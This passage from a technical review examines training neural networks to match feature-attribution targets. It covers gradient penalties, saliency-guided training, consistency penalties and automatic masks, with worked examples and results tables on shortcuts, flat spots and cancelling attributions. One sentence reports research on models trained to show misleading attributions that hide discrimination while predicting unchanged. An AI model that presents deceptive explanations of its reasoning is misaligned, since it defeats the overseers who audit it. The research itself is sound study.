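Ross and colleagues saw more erratic behaviour when the penalty term was a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy. In Rieger and colleagues' skin-cancer experiments, the input-gradient penalty made the loss overflow at learning rates above 0.00001.

The ReLU unit shows how this can happen. With λ = 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.001, the first step changes w₂ from 0.8 to −2.8 and v from 1.5 to −0.42. If the unit stays active, the penalty goes from 1.44 to 1.38, then to 125, and then to about 22 million. Each step moves at least one weight past zero, and the larger weights make the next gradient steeper. In a deep network, the attribution contains a product of weights from every layer, so doubling the weights in ten layers can multiply the squared attribution by about a million.

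The 2017 experiments used the same λ without such a collapse, probably in part because they used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step. A lower learning rate also prevents the overshoot, but it can leave the network undertrained, as probably happened in the skin-cancer experiments. Rieger and colleagues kept λ fixed but expected that setting it in proportion to the ordinary loss could make training more stable.

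## Can these penalties help when nobody has marked the right features?

Marking features takes work, and nobody can mark a shortcut they haven't noticed, so researchers have looked for ways to train on explanations without hand-made masks. Some penalize every input gradient, or train a network to ignore whatever has a small gradient. Others require explanations to stay consistent when an image is flipped, take the marks from another model, or train a series of networks that each avoid what the earlier ones used.

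Images and labels alone can't show which feature is the shortcut. Two skin-lesion archives could have identical images and labels, but the coloured patches could be calibration charts in one and the results of a reliable lab test that every clinic will keep using in the other. A training method that receives only the images and labels treats both archives the same way, so it handles the patches wrongly in one of them. Without a mask, either some other source has to show whether the patches are a shortcut, or a general preference, such as Erion and colleagues' priors for smooth or sparse attributions, has to happen to penalize the shortcut.

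### Penalizing every input gradient

In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation, Drucker and Le Cun's uniform penalty, as a defence against adversarial examples. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in different fonts).

A simple adversarial attack moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a small ε, this raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute input gradients, so a penalty that shrinks those gradients also weakens the attack.

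When the attack size ε was large, the penalized networks were the most resistant to attacks designed against other networks. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, sometimes did slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the size used in its training. The penalized networks still seemed vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients, and those attacks also fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training worked best against most attacks. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training nearly tripled it. These accuracy tests used single-step attacks, so they provide little evidence about attacks that take more steps.

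Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a pilot study with 11 people to see whether the attacked images made sense to humans. The attacks altered each image until the network predicted a chosen wrong digit.

| Network | MNIST: people also saw the wrong digit | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: people also saw the wrong digit | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
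| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

Attacks more often had to make the image look like another digit to fool the penalized network. The differences in how often the network's mistakes were reasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so the evidence is only suggestive.

None of this stops a network from using a shortcut, and the penalty can even encourage it to. Suppose a linear classifier needs a score of 2, and it can use a real feature with the value 1 or a shortcut with the value 3. Using only the real feature takes a weight of 2 and gives a squared gradient of 4, while using only the shortcut takes a weight of 0.67 and gives 0.44. The penalty is lowest, at 0.40, with weights of 0.2 on the real feature and 0.6 on the shortcut, and the shortcut then supplies 90% of the score. A uniform penalty pushes the model towards features that vary a lot, and a bright patch varies more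 than the faint border of a lesion.

### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the observation that attribution maps are often noisy. If a network doesn't need a feature, the gradient on that feature should be close to zero, but ordinary training often leaves it fluctuating. Their method repeats these steps for each batch:

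1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature.
2. Sort the features by gradient and select the lowest k, for example half the pixels.
3. Make a copy of the input with those features replaced. Images and time series get random values from the feature's normal range. In text, the last high-ranking word takes the place of each low-ranking one.
4. Run the network on both versions.
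5. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions.

The KL divergence is Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the prediction for the original and Q is the prediction for the copy. It is zero if the predictions match. If the original gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the copy gives 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.12. Ismail and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout. Their formula sorts gradients by signed value, but they describe gradients near zero as uninformative, so an implementation should probably sort by absolute value.

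The method needs no second derivatives, because the gradient only decides which features to replace. The loss contains no attributions and directly penalizes reliance on the replaced features, as measured by how much the prediction changes. Training is still slower. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and training took about 2.6 hours instead of 47 minutes. The method also doubled the memory needed. Fine-tuning an already trained network took 70 epochs, compared with 124 from scratch.

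Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.6% to 96.9% for a VGG16 on photographs of 260 bird species. The gradient maps became visibly cleaner. To test them on MNIST, Ismail and colleagues turned the highest-ranked pixels black in stages and recorded the accuracy. A faster drop in accuracy suggests that the ranking found pixels the network needed. The area under the accuracy curve was 46% smaller with guided training, and 33% smaller when they only fine-tuned.

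The text experiments used a bidirectional LSTM and two deletion scores. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the predicted probability falls without the top-ranked words, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls with only those words, so lower is better. The table gives the scores for input gradients and for a baseline that ranks words at random. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a source text supports a claim, and in e-SNLI whether one sentence follows from another.

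| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | Guided | Random words | Sufficiency: ordinary | Guided | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

The gain is clear on the film reviews, but the changes on the other two datasets are small. Sufficiency is also a poor measure of explanations on those two datasets, because random words scored better on it than the top-ranked words even after guided training.

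The time-series experiments used ten artificial datasets in which the researchers knew which measurements carried the signal. They scored each attribution method by how precisely it found those measurements, minus the score of a random ranking on the same network. With integrated gradients, this margin rose from 0.233 to 0.291 for a temporal convolutional network and from 0.188 to 0.245 for an LSTM with attention. A plain LSTM improved but stayed below the random ranking. For transformers, precision fell with five of the six attribution methods, which is discouraging because most current language models are transformers.

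Guided training could also reinforce a model's reliance on a shortcut. If a skin classifier already relies on the coloured patch, many lesion pixels may have small gradients. The method then replaces those pixels with noise and trains the classifier to give the same answer without them.

### Do better deletion scores mean better explanations?

Ismail and colleagues conclude that their training makes explanations more faithful, so that the explanations better reflect what drives the prediction. Most of their evidence comes from tests that delete features, and their networks trained on inputs with features replaced. The sufficiency test removes low-ranked words and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which is almost the same as the training task.

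For example, an ordinary network might give a review's correct label a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.70 with only the top-ranked fifth of the words, and 0.50 with a random fifth. After training on masked reviews, the same three probabilities might be 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65. Sufficiency, the drop from the first probability to the second, has improved from 0.20 to 0.05. But the probability is still 0.20 higher with the top-ranked words than with random ones, so the network has become better at classifying shortened reviews without the ranking improving.

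Comprehensiveness is harder to interpret because training could push it either way. If the network learns to tolerate missing words in general, it will lose less confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, which lowers the score. But if it learns to ignore low-ranked words, the words left after removal will contribute little to its prediction, which raises the score. In the second case, the score rises because the network relies on fewer words, which doesn't show that gradients describe the new network more accurately than they described the old one.

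Several controls could separate these explanations. The simplest is to score random rankings separately on each network, as in the example. Ismail and colleagues did this for the time series, but their text results include only one random score per dataset. A stronger control would train a third network with the same loss and the same number of replaced features, but choose the features at random. If its deletion scores rose as much as the guided network's, the gains would come from practice with damaged inputs. Researchers could also delete features from the guided network in the order given by the ordinary network's attributions. Ismail and colleagues report neither of the last two tests.

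A network may fail on a damaged input simply because the input looks strange. The image deletion test therefore used only MNIST, where black pixels are normal. Retraining the network after each deletion is a well-known remedy, but a retrained network can switch to other features that carry the same information. On MNIST, retraining gave a different accuracy curve from turning pixels black.

The time-series results are the best evidence for the claim, because they compare attributions with known signals and subtract each network's own random score. But a network doesn't have to use every measurement that carries a signal, so attributions that find more of these measurements don't necessarily describe the network better.

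Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *From Attribution to Action*, which retested saliency-guided training with ResNet-18 on eight image datasets. It beat ordinary training on only three datasets for sufficiency and three for comprehensiveness, and accuracy was lower on seven. They used Grad-CAM to explain the models, whereas saliency-guided training works on input gradients, which may account for some of the difference from earlier results. Even so, any gain in faithfulness doesn't seem to carry over reliably to another network and attribution method.

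### Explanations that follow the image

Flipping a photograph of a dog moves the dog to the other side, and the evidence for "dog" should move with it. Consistency penalties train the model toward A(t(x)) ≈ t(A(x)), where x is the photograph, t is the flip and A gives the attribution map.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, a preprint from July 2026, takes the target from the network's own explanation of the original image. It uses a region search much like Chen and colleagues', but with 16 regions, and stops when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7. Training then flips the image and adds two penalties. The first applies when another region scores above, or within a small margin of, the flipped counterpart of the original choice. The second applies when the flipped counterparts together don't exceed the 0.7 threshold by that same margin.

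To limit bad targets, the method uses only images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and only when the selected regions are small. It applies the penalty every twentieth step and needs no second derivatives. An epoch on ImageNet took 5.4 hours and 38.9 GB of memory, compared with 2.6 hours and 33.7 GB for ordinary fine-tuning.

With a ViT-B/16 vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between the regions selected before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The insertion score, which measures how quickly confidence rises as regions appear on a black image, rose from 0.45 to 0.68. The deletion score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%.

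The deletion-score problem is especially clear here because the researchers computed all three scores with the same region search that the training targets. The 0.7 penalty also trains the network to be confident about an image that is mostly black, which is close to what insertion measures. With their own search, the share of attribution inside the boxes around objects rose from 55.1% to 68.3%. With Grad-ECLIP, an attribution method that played no part in training, it rose only from 74.0% to 75.0%.

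Accuracy on changed images doesn't have this problem. It rose by an average of 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, across cropping, rotation, warping and scaling. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, the vision transformer scored 40.9% with the new method, 39.1% with an older consistency penalty applied to Grad-ECLIP maps, and 36.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the new method's learning rate was a quarter of the older penalty's. This could explain some of its advantage, because a lower rate keeps a network closer to its pretrained state. The preprint also seems unfinished. It contains notes about details still to check and gives the average size of the selected regions as 37% in one table and 24% in another, apparently for the same network.

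A classifier can give consistent explanations while relying on the wrong feature. For example, a coloured patch flips along with the image, so a classifier that uses the patch in both versions satisfies the consistency penalty perfectly.

### Marks from another model

A developer could also draw the masks automatically. Segmentation models such as Segment Anything (SAM) outline objects, but they have no information about the classifier's task. Hong and colleagues show a photograph of dogs in which SAM mainly picked out the surroundings.

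An alternative, ALIGN, trains a second, small network to draw a soft mask for each image. The training objective favors masks that make the classifier confident about the correct label when it is given only the marked area, and unconfident when it is given only the rest. Two further terms keep the masks small and smooth. The classifier is trained to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask, and updates alternate between the two networks.

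The mask therefore comes from the classifier's own confidence, combined with the labels. Suppose a skin classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.95 when given only the patch and 0.30 when given everything else. A mask on the patch then scores 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and a mask on everything else scores −0.65. The mask network would learn to mark the patch, and the classifier would learn to rely mainly on it.

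Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, which consists of four collections of photographs with the same five classes. They trained on one collection and tested on another. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in eight of the twelve pairs but did worse than ordinary training in the other four. Its average accuracy across all twelve was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training and 63.4% for saliency-guided training.

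They also replaced the learned masks with other targets to test how much the content of a mask matters. These tests used held-out images from the same source as the training images, on the four VLCS collections and four sets of wildlife-camera photographs. Compared with no mask, the learned masks raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. Masks from SAM raised it on only two of the eight datasets. A meaningless mask, the brightness of each pixel, lowered it by 0.4 points on average but nearly matched the learned mask on one VLCS collection (86.90% against 86.91%). The learned masks therefore seem to help overall, but an improvement on a single dataset is weak evidence that a mask marked the right features.

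For text, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) gets part of its prior from a much larger model. The task is to sort short requests into types, such as setting an alarm or asking about one. The method gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct a request and the list of possible types, hides words at random, and records the probability the model assigns to the correct type each time. A linear model fitted to these results gives each word a score. The method combines these scores with LIME scores from the same large model and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa-Base classifier already trained on the data. It then trains a new RoBERTa-Base with a squared penalty on the difference between its own integrated gradients and the combined scores.

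The table gives accuracy in percent with five training examples per class.

| Prior | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| Integrated gradients from an earlier RoBERTa | 77.0 | 79.1 | 89.6 |
| All three combined | 79.1 | 78.6 | 89.7 |

Copying an earlier RoBERTa's attributions adds no outside knowledge, but it did about as well as the combined prior on two of the three datasets. The large model made a clear difference only on HWU64.

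With all the Banking77 training data, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5%, and accuracy on deliberately misleading requests rose from 70.3% to 85.0%. GPT-4o made the misleading requests by adding or swapping in keywords from a different type of request. The researchers picked those keywords using the new method's own word scores, so the test may favour that method. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also improved on Banking77. Practice with deletion can't explain that gain, because this network never trained on texts with missing words, but a comparison with random rankings would still have been useful.

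Of these automatic sources, the large language model is the most promising for discouraging shortcuts, because it didn't learn the task from the same dataset. If every alarm request in the training data happened to contain the word "please", Llama would probably not give that word a high score. The earlier RoBERTa model, which learned from that data, probably would, so combining the two sources would put some of the shortcut back into the prior. A language model helps less when the misleading association is common in ordinary writing, such as the one between identity terms and abuse.

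### Find another explanation

Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017 to leave the choice between features to a person. Their "find-another-explanation" procedure first trains an ordinary network and marks, for each training example, the features whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one. It then trains a second network with the 2017 penalty on those features, adds the features that network used to the penalized set, trains a third, and continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then examines the networks and picks the one whose explanations make sense. The number of accurate networks also roughly indicates how much redundant information the data contain, and examples on which the networks disagree are good ones to check first.

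On Toy Color, where either of two rules can classify every image, the first network used one rule and the second used the other. The third did no better than guessing, as it should, since no other rule exists.

On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had smaller gradients on the flower features than the first network. They also had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one round of masking raised accuracy to that of a network trained without grey squares, although the procedure had no information about the squares.

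Later rounds were less reliable. By the last round on Decoy MNIST, some networks had begun to use the squares again. By then the mask probably covered much of the digits too, so the networks could not classify the images accurately without using penalized features. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable from round to round.

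Decoy MNIST also suits the procedure unusually well. The square covers 2% of the image, and the 67% cutoff typically marks 2–5% of the features, so one round can remove nearly all of the shortcut and little else. The procedure could not isolate a colour cast, because the cast covers the object too. The order of the networks doesn't show which one uses the right features. If the first network had relied on the digits, the procedure would have masked them and pushed the second network towards the squares.

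The expert can't use validation accuracy to choose among the networks when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. The expert has to recognize the shortcut in the attributions, or suspect it strongly enough to change that feature in a few examples and see which networks' predictions change.

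## Why can a feature with near-zero attribution still drive the prediction?

An expert who compares networks by their attributions assumes that a feature with near-zero attribution has little effect on the prediction. Every explanation penalty depends on the same assumption.

In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the input gradient for x₂ is w₂ at every input, so a zero gradient means that changing x₂ never changes the output. Integrated gradients give x₂ an attribution of w₂ times the difference between x₂ and its reference value, so a zero attribution also means that w₂ is zero, unless x₂ equals its reference value. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on a linear model, every attribution method that satisfies completeness and two other common axioms reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input.

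Because neural networks are nonlinear, "the output does not depend on this feature" can mean several things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three: a function can ignore the feature everywhere, ignore it in some neighbourhood of one input, or have a derivative of zero with respect to it at that input. For smooth functions, each property implies the next, but none implies the one before it. A developer who marks a shortcut wants the network to ignore it everywhere, but the 2017 loss measures only the derivative at each training example.

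### A flat spot at every training example

Suppose x is a yes/no feature, coded as 1 or 0, and the output is:

f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π)

The gradient is 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, but changing the feature from "no" to "yes" raises the output from 0 to 1. The output rises only between these two values, where there are no examples, so a penalty on the squared gradient is zero on the entire dataset for any λ. Checking slightly further from each example would hardly help, because the second derivative is also zero at both values, and moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by only 0.006.

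Features with more than two values can have the same problem. A pixel usually takes one of 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The function x − sin(510πx)/(510π) stays within about 0.0006 of x, so its output rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from black to white, but its gradient is zero at all 256 levels. A network is very unlikely to learn a function with 255 tiny waves. The single smooth step in the yes/no example is much more plausible because it is an ordinary shape for a network's output, and saturation produces similar flat spots.

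In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network to classify points in a plane and marked the vertical coordinate as irrelevant. With the 2017 penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point, as intended, but it curved between those points, so the predicted class still depended on the vertical coordinate. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, and a theorem about a simpler kind of model suggests that gradient penalties need such smoothing more generally.

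### Class scores that shift together

A gap can also come from the choice of output to differentiate. The softmax depends only on the differences between the classes' raw scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function g(x) of the input. Adding g(x) to every score adds the gradient of g to each score's gradient.

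Suppose a classifier uses only a shortcut s, which is 1 in class A and −1 in class B. Its scores are 2s for class A and −2s for class B, so the gradient of the correct class's score has a size of 2 on every training example. Subtracting 2|s| from both scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities. When s is positive, class A's score becomes 0 and class B's becomes −4s. When s is negative, class A's score becomes 4s and class B's becomes 0. The correct class's score is now constant around every training example, so its gradient is zero. The classifier still gives the correct class a probability of 98%, and reversing the sign of s still lowers this to 2%.

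The 2017 loss avoids this problem because it differentiates log probabilities, which the shift does not affect. Methods based on one class's raw score still have the problem, and Srinivas and Fleuret count Grad-CAM among them. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes the opposite case, in which a feature has no effect on a class's probability near the input but the gradient of the raw score can have any size. A penalty on that gradient could then suppress a feature that was not affecting the prediction.

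Gradients of the loss can also vary, but with some effect on the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret add a wave of height ε and frequency m to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient with respect to a feature can change by up to 10.

Ordinary training does not aim to make gradients informative, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why they usually look that way. They hypothesized that the raw scores of trained networks also reflect how typical an image is of its class. One of their experiments tested how well gradients identify the pixels a network relies on. They took an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), replaced the lowest-gradient pixels with the image's mean value, and measured the network's accuracy. They then repeated the test on the same network with pixels ranked by other networks' gradients. The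 gradients of a network trained with a gradient penalty identified the dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Because every test measured the same network's accuracy, the penalized network's greater tolerance of damaged images cannot explain the result.

Researchers have also trained models to show misleading attributions while predicting as before. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys work on explanations that conceal discrimination.

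### Averages that cancel

Integrated gradients handle the yes/no example correctly. With a reference of 0, they assign the feature an attribution of 1, the full rise in the output. But they average gradients with their signs, so positive and negative values can cancel. Consider this function at the input (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0):

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂(1 − 2x₁)

Raising x₂ raises the output when x₁ is below 0.5 and lowers it when x₁ is above 0.5. On the straight line from the reference to the input, both features rise together, so the gradient on x₂ falls steadily from 1 to −1. This gradient averages zero, so the attribution to x₂ is zero. The attribution to x₁ is −1, which equals the whole change in the output, so completeness holds. Yet setting x₂ to 0 changes the output from −1 to 0.

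The input gradient does better here because it is −1 at (1, 1). The table compares three penalties on functions that all rely on the feature. The average squared gradient corresponds to the one-sample penalty in the first two rows, where the feature differs from its reference by 1.

| Function and feature | Input and reference | Squared input gradient | Squared integrated gradients | Average squared gradient on the line | A change that reveals the reliance |
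|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − sin(2πx)/(2π), feature x | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | x from 1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 0 |
| x₂(1 − 2x₁), feature x₂ | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | x₂ from 1 to 0 moves the output from −1 to 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), feature x₁ | (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | x₁ from 0.5 to 2.5 moves the output from 0 to 1 |

The function in the last row comes from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses it to show how gradients and integrated gradients can both fail. The unit is off along the whole line, so its gradient is zero there, and averaging or squaring it still gives zero.

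Using many references drawn from the data does not always prevent cancellation. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always agree in the training data, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. For the function x₂(1 − 2x₁), the exact expected-gradients attribution to x₂ is zero on every training example. The attribution is also zero under the usual form of SHAP, which replaces missing features with values drawn from the data. SHAP gives x₂ an attribution of 0.5 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but a penalty computed on the training examples never includes those inputs.

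*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a stronger example, in which the data lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, yet the function gives different outputs at points of the ring that differ only in that feature. This is possible because SHAP evaluates the function at combinations of feature values off the ring, and the function's values there can offset the first feature's effect on the ring.

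*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a feature's attribution can be zero however the output responds to that feature near the input. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For any attribution, any response to a feature near one input, and any reference outside that neighbourhood, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with exactly that attribution and response, because the function's shape further away can make up the difference. If nothing else is known about the model, a test of sensitivity that uses only the attribution therefore cannot be guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

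The theorem concerns one input and the worst possible model, whereas a penalty acts on thousands of inputs at once. Cancellation on all of them is a much stricter condition, although the two features that always agree meet it. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks not designed to mislead, on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted an unusually large effect on the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. Gradients are suited to such small changes, but integrated gradients are not designed to measure them, so the results are weaker evidence about large changes, such as removing a patch.

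### Features that substitute for one another

In the cases so far, the attribution measures reliance on the marked feature poorly. Even a penalty that measures this reliance correctly may not solve the developer's problem.

If x₁ and x₂ always agree in the data, the models 3x₂ and 3x₁ make identical predictions. When x₂ is marked for the gradient penalty, the first model has a squared gradient of 9 with respect to x₂ and the second has zero, so the penalty favors 3x₁. That model doesn't rely on x₂, and its attribution of zero is correct. But x₁ carries the same information as x₂, so on data like the training data the model still predicts exactly what 3x₂ would have.

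Whether this counts as success depends on why the developer marked x₂. If x₂ is an expensive laboratory test and x₁ is a cheap one with the same result, the penalty has worked. But suppose x₂ is the coloured patch in a skin photograph and x₁ is a tint that the patch casts on the surrounding skin. Both come from the calibration chart, so the penalized classifier would still miss cancers photographed beside a chart.

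A model does not always switch to an available substitute during training. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment on Decoy MNIST, masks that covered only half of each grey square worked almost as well as full masks, even though the other half had the same shade. Perhaps a small convolutional network cannot easily respond to one half of a square and ignore the other. A substitute elsewhere in the image might be easier to use.

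A model can also spread its reliance over many copies of the same information. Suppose a patch has 100 equally bright pixels, all marked. A weight of 3 on one pixel gives a squared penalty of 9, while a weight of 0.03 on each of the 100 pixels gives a total penalty of 0.09. Brightening the whole patch from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3 in both cases. In the second case, each pixel's attribution is close to zero, but together the pixels can determine the prediction. A larger λ can compensate for the smaller penalty, but a person looking for bright spots on a heat map may find none.

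Substitutes matter most when the marked feature is a protected attribute, such as race. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness require the attribute to be irrelevant in different senses. Suppose a lender's model approves all applicants who live in one district and no others, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 live there. Group membership has zero attribution, even though the two groups' approval rates differ.

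| Definition of fairness | What it rules out | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness, written as a derivative | The prediction changes when only the recorded group changes | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Approval rates differ between groups | No, they are 80% and 20% |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates differ between groups among people with the same true outcome | Not if the same shares live in the district among those who would repay |
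| Counterfactual fairness | The prediction changes when a person's group changes, along with everything the group affects | Only if group membership does not affect where people live |

Penalizing the attribution to group membership helps towards only the first definition. A developer who wants demographic parity would also have to deal with the district.

### Parts of the network that the method leaves out

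Some attribution methods use only one layer of the network. In a transformer, for example, each layer mixes information between word positions, and attention weights describe how much each position contributes to the mixture. A penalty on the top layer's weights treats each position there as if it still represented only its original word.

Suppose a text has two words, with values x₁ and x₂, and a developer marks the second as one the model should not use. The first layer replaces the value at position 1 with ½x₁ + ½x₂, and the top layer then gives position 1 a weight of 1 and position 2 a weight of 0. The output is ½x₁ + ½x₂, so raising x₂ by 1 raises the output by 0.5, even though the marked word's position has no weight in the top layer. Training can therefore lower a penalty on that weight by mixing the values in an earlier layer, while the model still uses the marked word.

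*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) reports evidence of this evasion in text classifiers. It calls methods that use a single layer local and methods that cover most or all of the network global. One global method, attention rollout, combines the weights from all layers and would give the second word 0.5 in the example, which is also the gradient of the output with respect to x₂. Global methods therefore avoid this problem, though they can still have flat spots and cancellations.

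A penalty on a concept inside the network can fail similarly. For example, Fel and colleagues' network came to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not cover.

### What would justify the inference

A researcher can conclude that a model doesn't rely on a feature only if the output stays the same as the feature varies over its whole plausible range. Testing a yes/no feature takes only two evaluations per example. A patch needs more, because it can vary in colour, size and position as well as being present or absent.

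If changing a feature changes the output even once, the model relies on that feature. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because an untested change might still have an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random trials are enough to detect an effect when the output's maximum rate of change is known. Suppose a researcher varies a feature within 5% and wants to detect a 1% change in the output, and the output changes no faster than the feature. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five trials. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. For a trained network, the maximum rate is usually unknown and may be much higher.

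Averaging the results can also hide a feature's effect. In x₂(1 − 2x₁), changing x₂ from 1 to 0 raises the output by 1 when x₁ is 1 and lowers it by 1 when x₁ is 0. If both cases are equally common, the average change is zero, just as the average gradient was. Raskutti and colleagues avoid this by defining global reliance as the largest absolute difference in output between any two inputs that differ only in that feature. Averaging the absolute changes would also work here.

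Whether to hold a feature's substitutes fixed or change them too depends on the question. To test whether a lender's model reads the recorded group, a researcher changes that entry and holds the district fixed. Testing whether a skin classifier relies on the calibration chart as an object requires removing the patch and its tint together. Retraining a model without the feature tests whether accuracy depends on having it. If x₁ and x₂ always agree, a model retrained without x₂ loses no accuracy, but the output of the original model, ½x₁ + ½x₂, still changes when x₂ changes.

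Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's exact SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values that the features take in the data, the function doesn't depend on that feature over those combinations. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP, so that features that always agree in the original data no longer do. For x₂(1 − 2x₁), shuffling produces the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), where x₂ has a nonzero SHAP value. The method is meant for checking finished models, and it suits tables better than photographs, because shuffling each pixel separately would destroy the image.

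Assigning the feature at random is another way to separate it from its substitutes. Raskutti and colleagues show that when a feature's value is random, any statistical association between it and the outcome reflects a causal effect. The same reasoning applies to a model's predictions on the Decoy MNIST test images, where the square's shade is random. If the predictions vary systematically with the shade, the shade is causing them to vary.

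Nobody can randomly assign a loan applicant's race, and changing only the race entry in a table ignores everything race has affected in the applicant's life, such as income or address. Popoola and Sheppard argue that observational data alone cannot show whether a model's explanations are fair in this causal sense. A researcher must also assume which features the protected attribute influences.

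## Do penalized models rely on different features, or only report different ones?

A network can in principle lower an explanation penalty while still using the penalized feature. Researchers check whether trained networks do this by applying attribution methods that the penalty did not use, or by testing on data where relying on that feature no longer works. The two kinds of evidence often disagree. Some networks' attributions become better placed without their predictions improving, while others generalize better even though their attributions stay the same or get worse.

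### A penalty on attention, checked with other methods

Ferreira and colleagues report the most direct test in the 2025 version of their paper. They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used a heuristic from earlier work to produce a rationale for each sentence, and the penalty was the average difference between the attributions and the rationale. They repeated each training run with 15 random seeds.

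They tried three guided attributions: the top layer's attention, attention rollout (which combines the attention weights of all layers) and the input gradient multiplied by the input. They then measured how well attributions from these three methods, and from two that no penalty had used, matched the rationales. The two additional methods, ALTI and DecompX, trace how information from each word mixes and moves through all the layers. The score is the chance, in percent, that a rationale word ranks above a word outside the rationale, so 50 is no better than guessing.

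| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 |
| Penalty on attention, forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Penalty on rollout, forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 |
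| Penalty on rollout alone, no labels | 81.1 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 77.1 | – |

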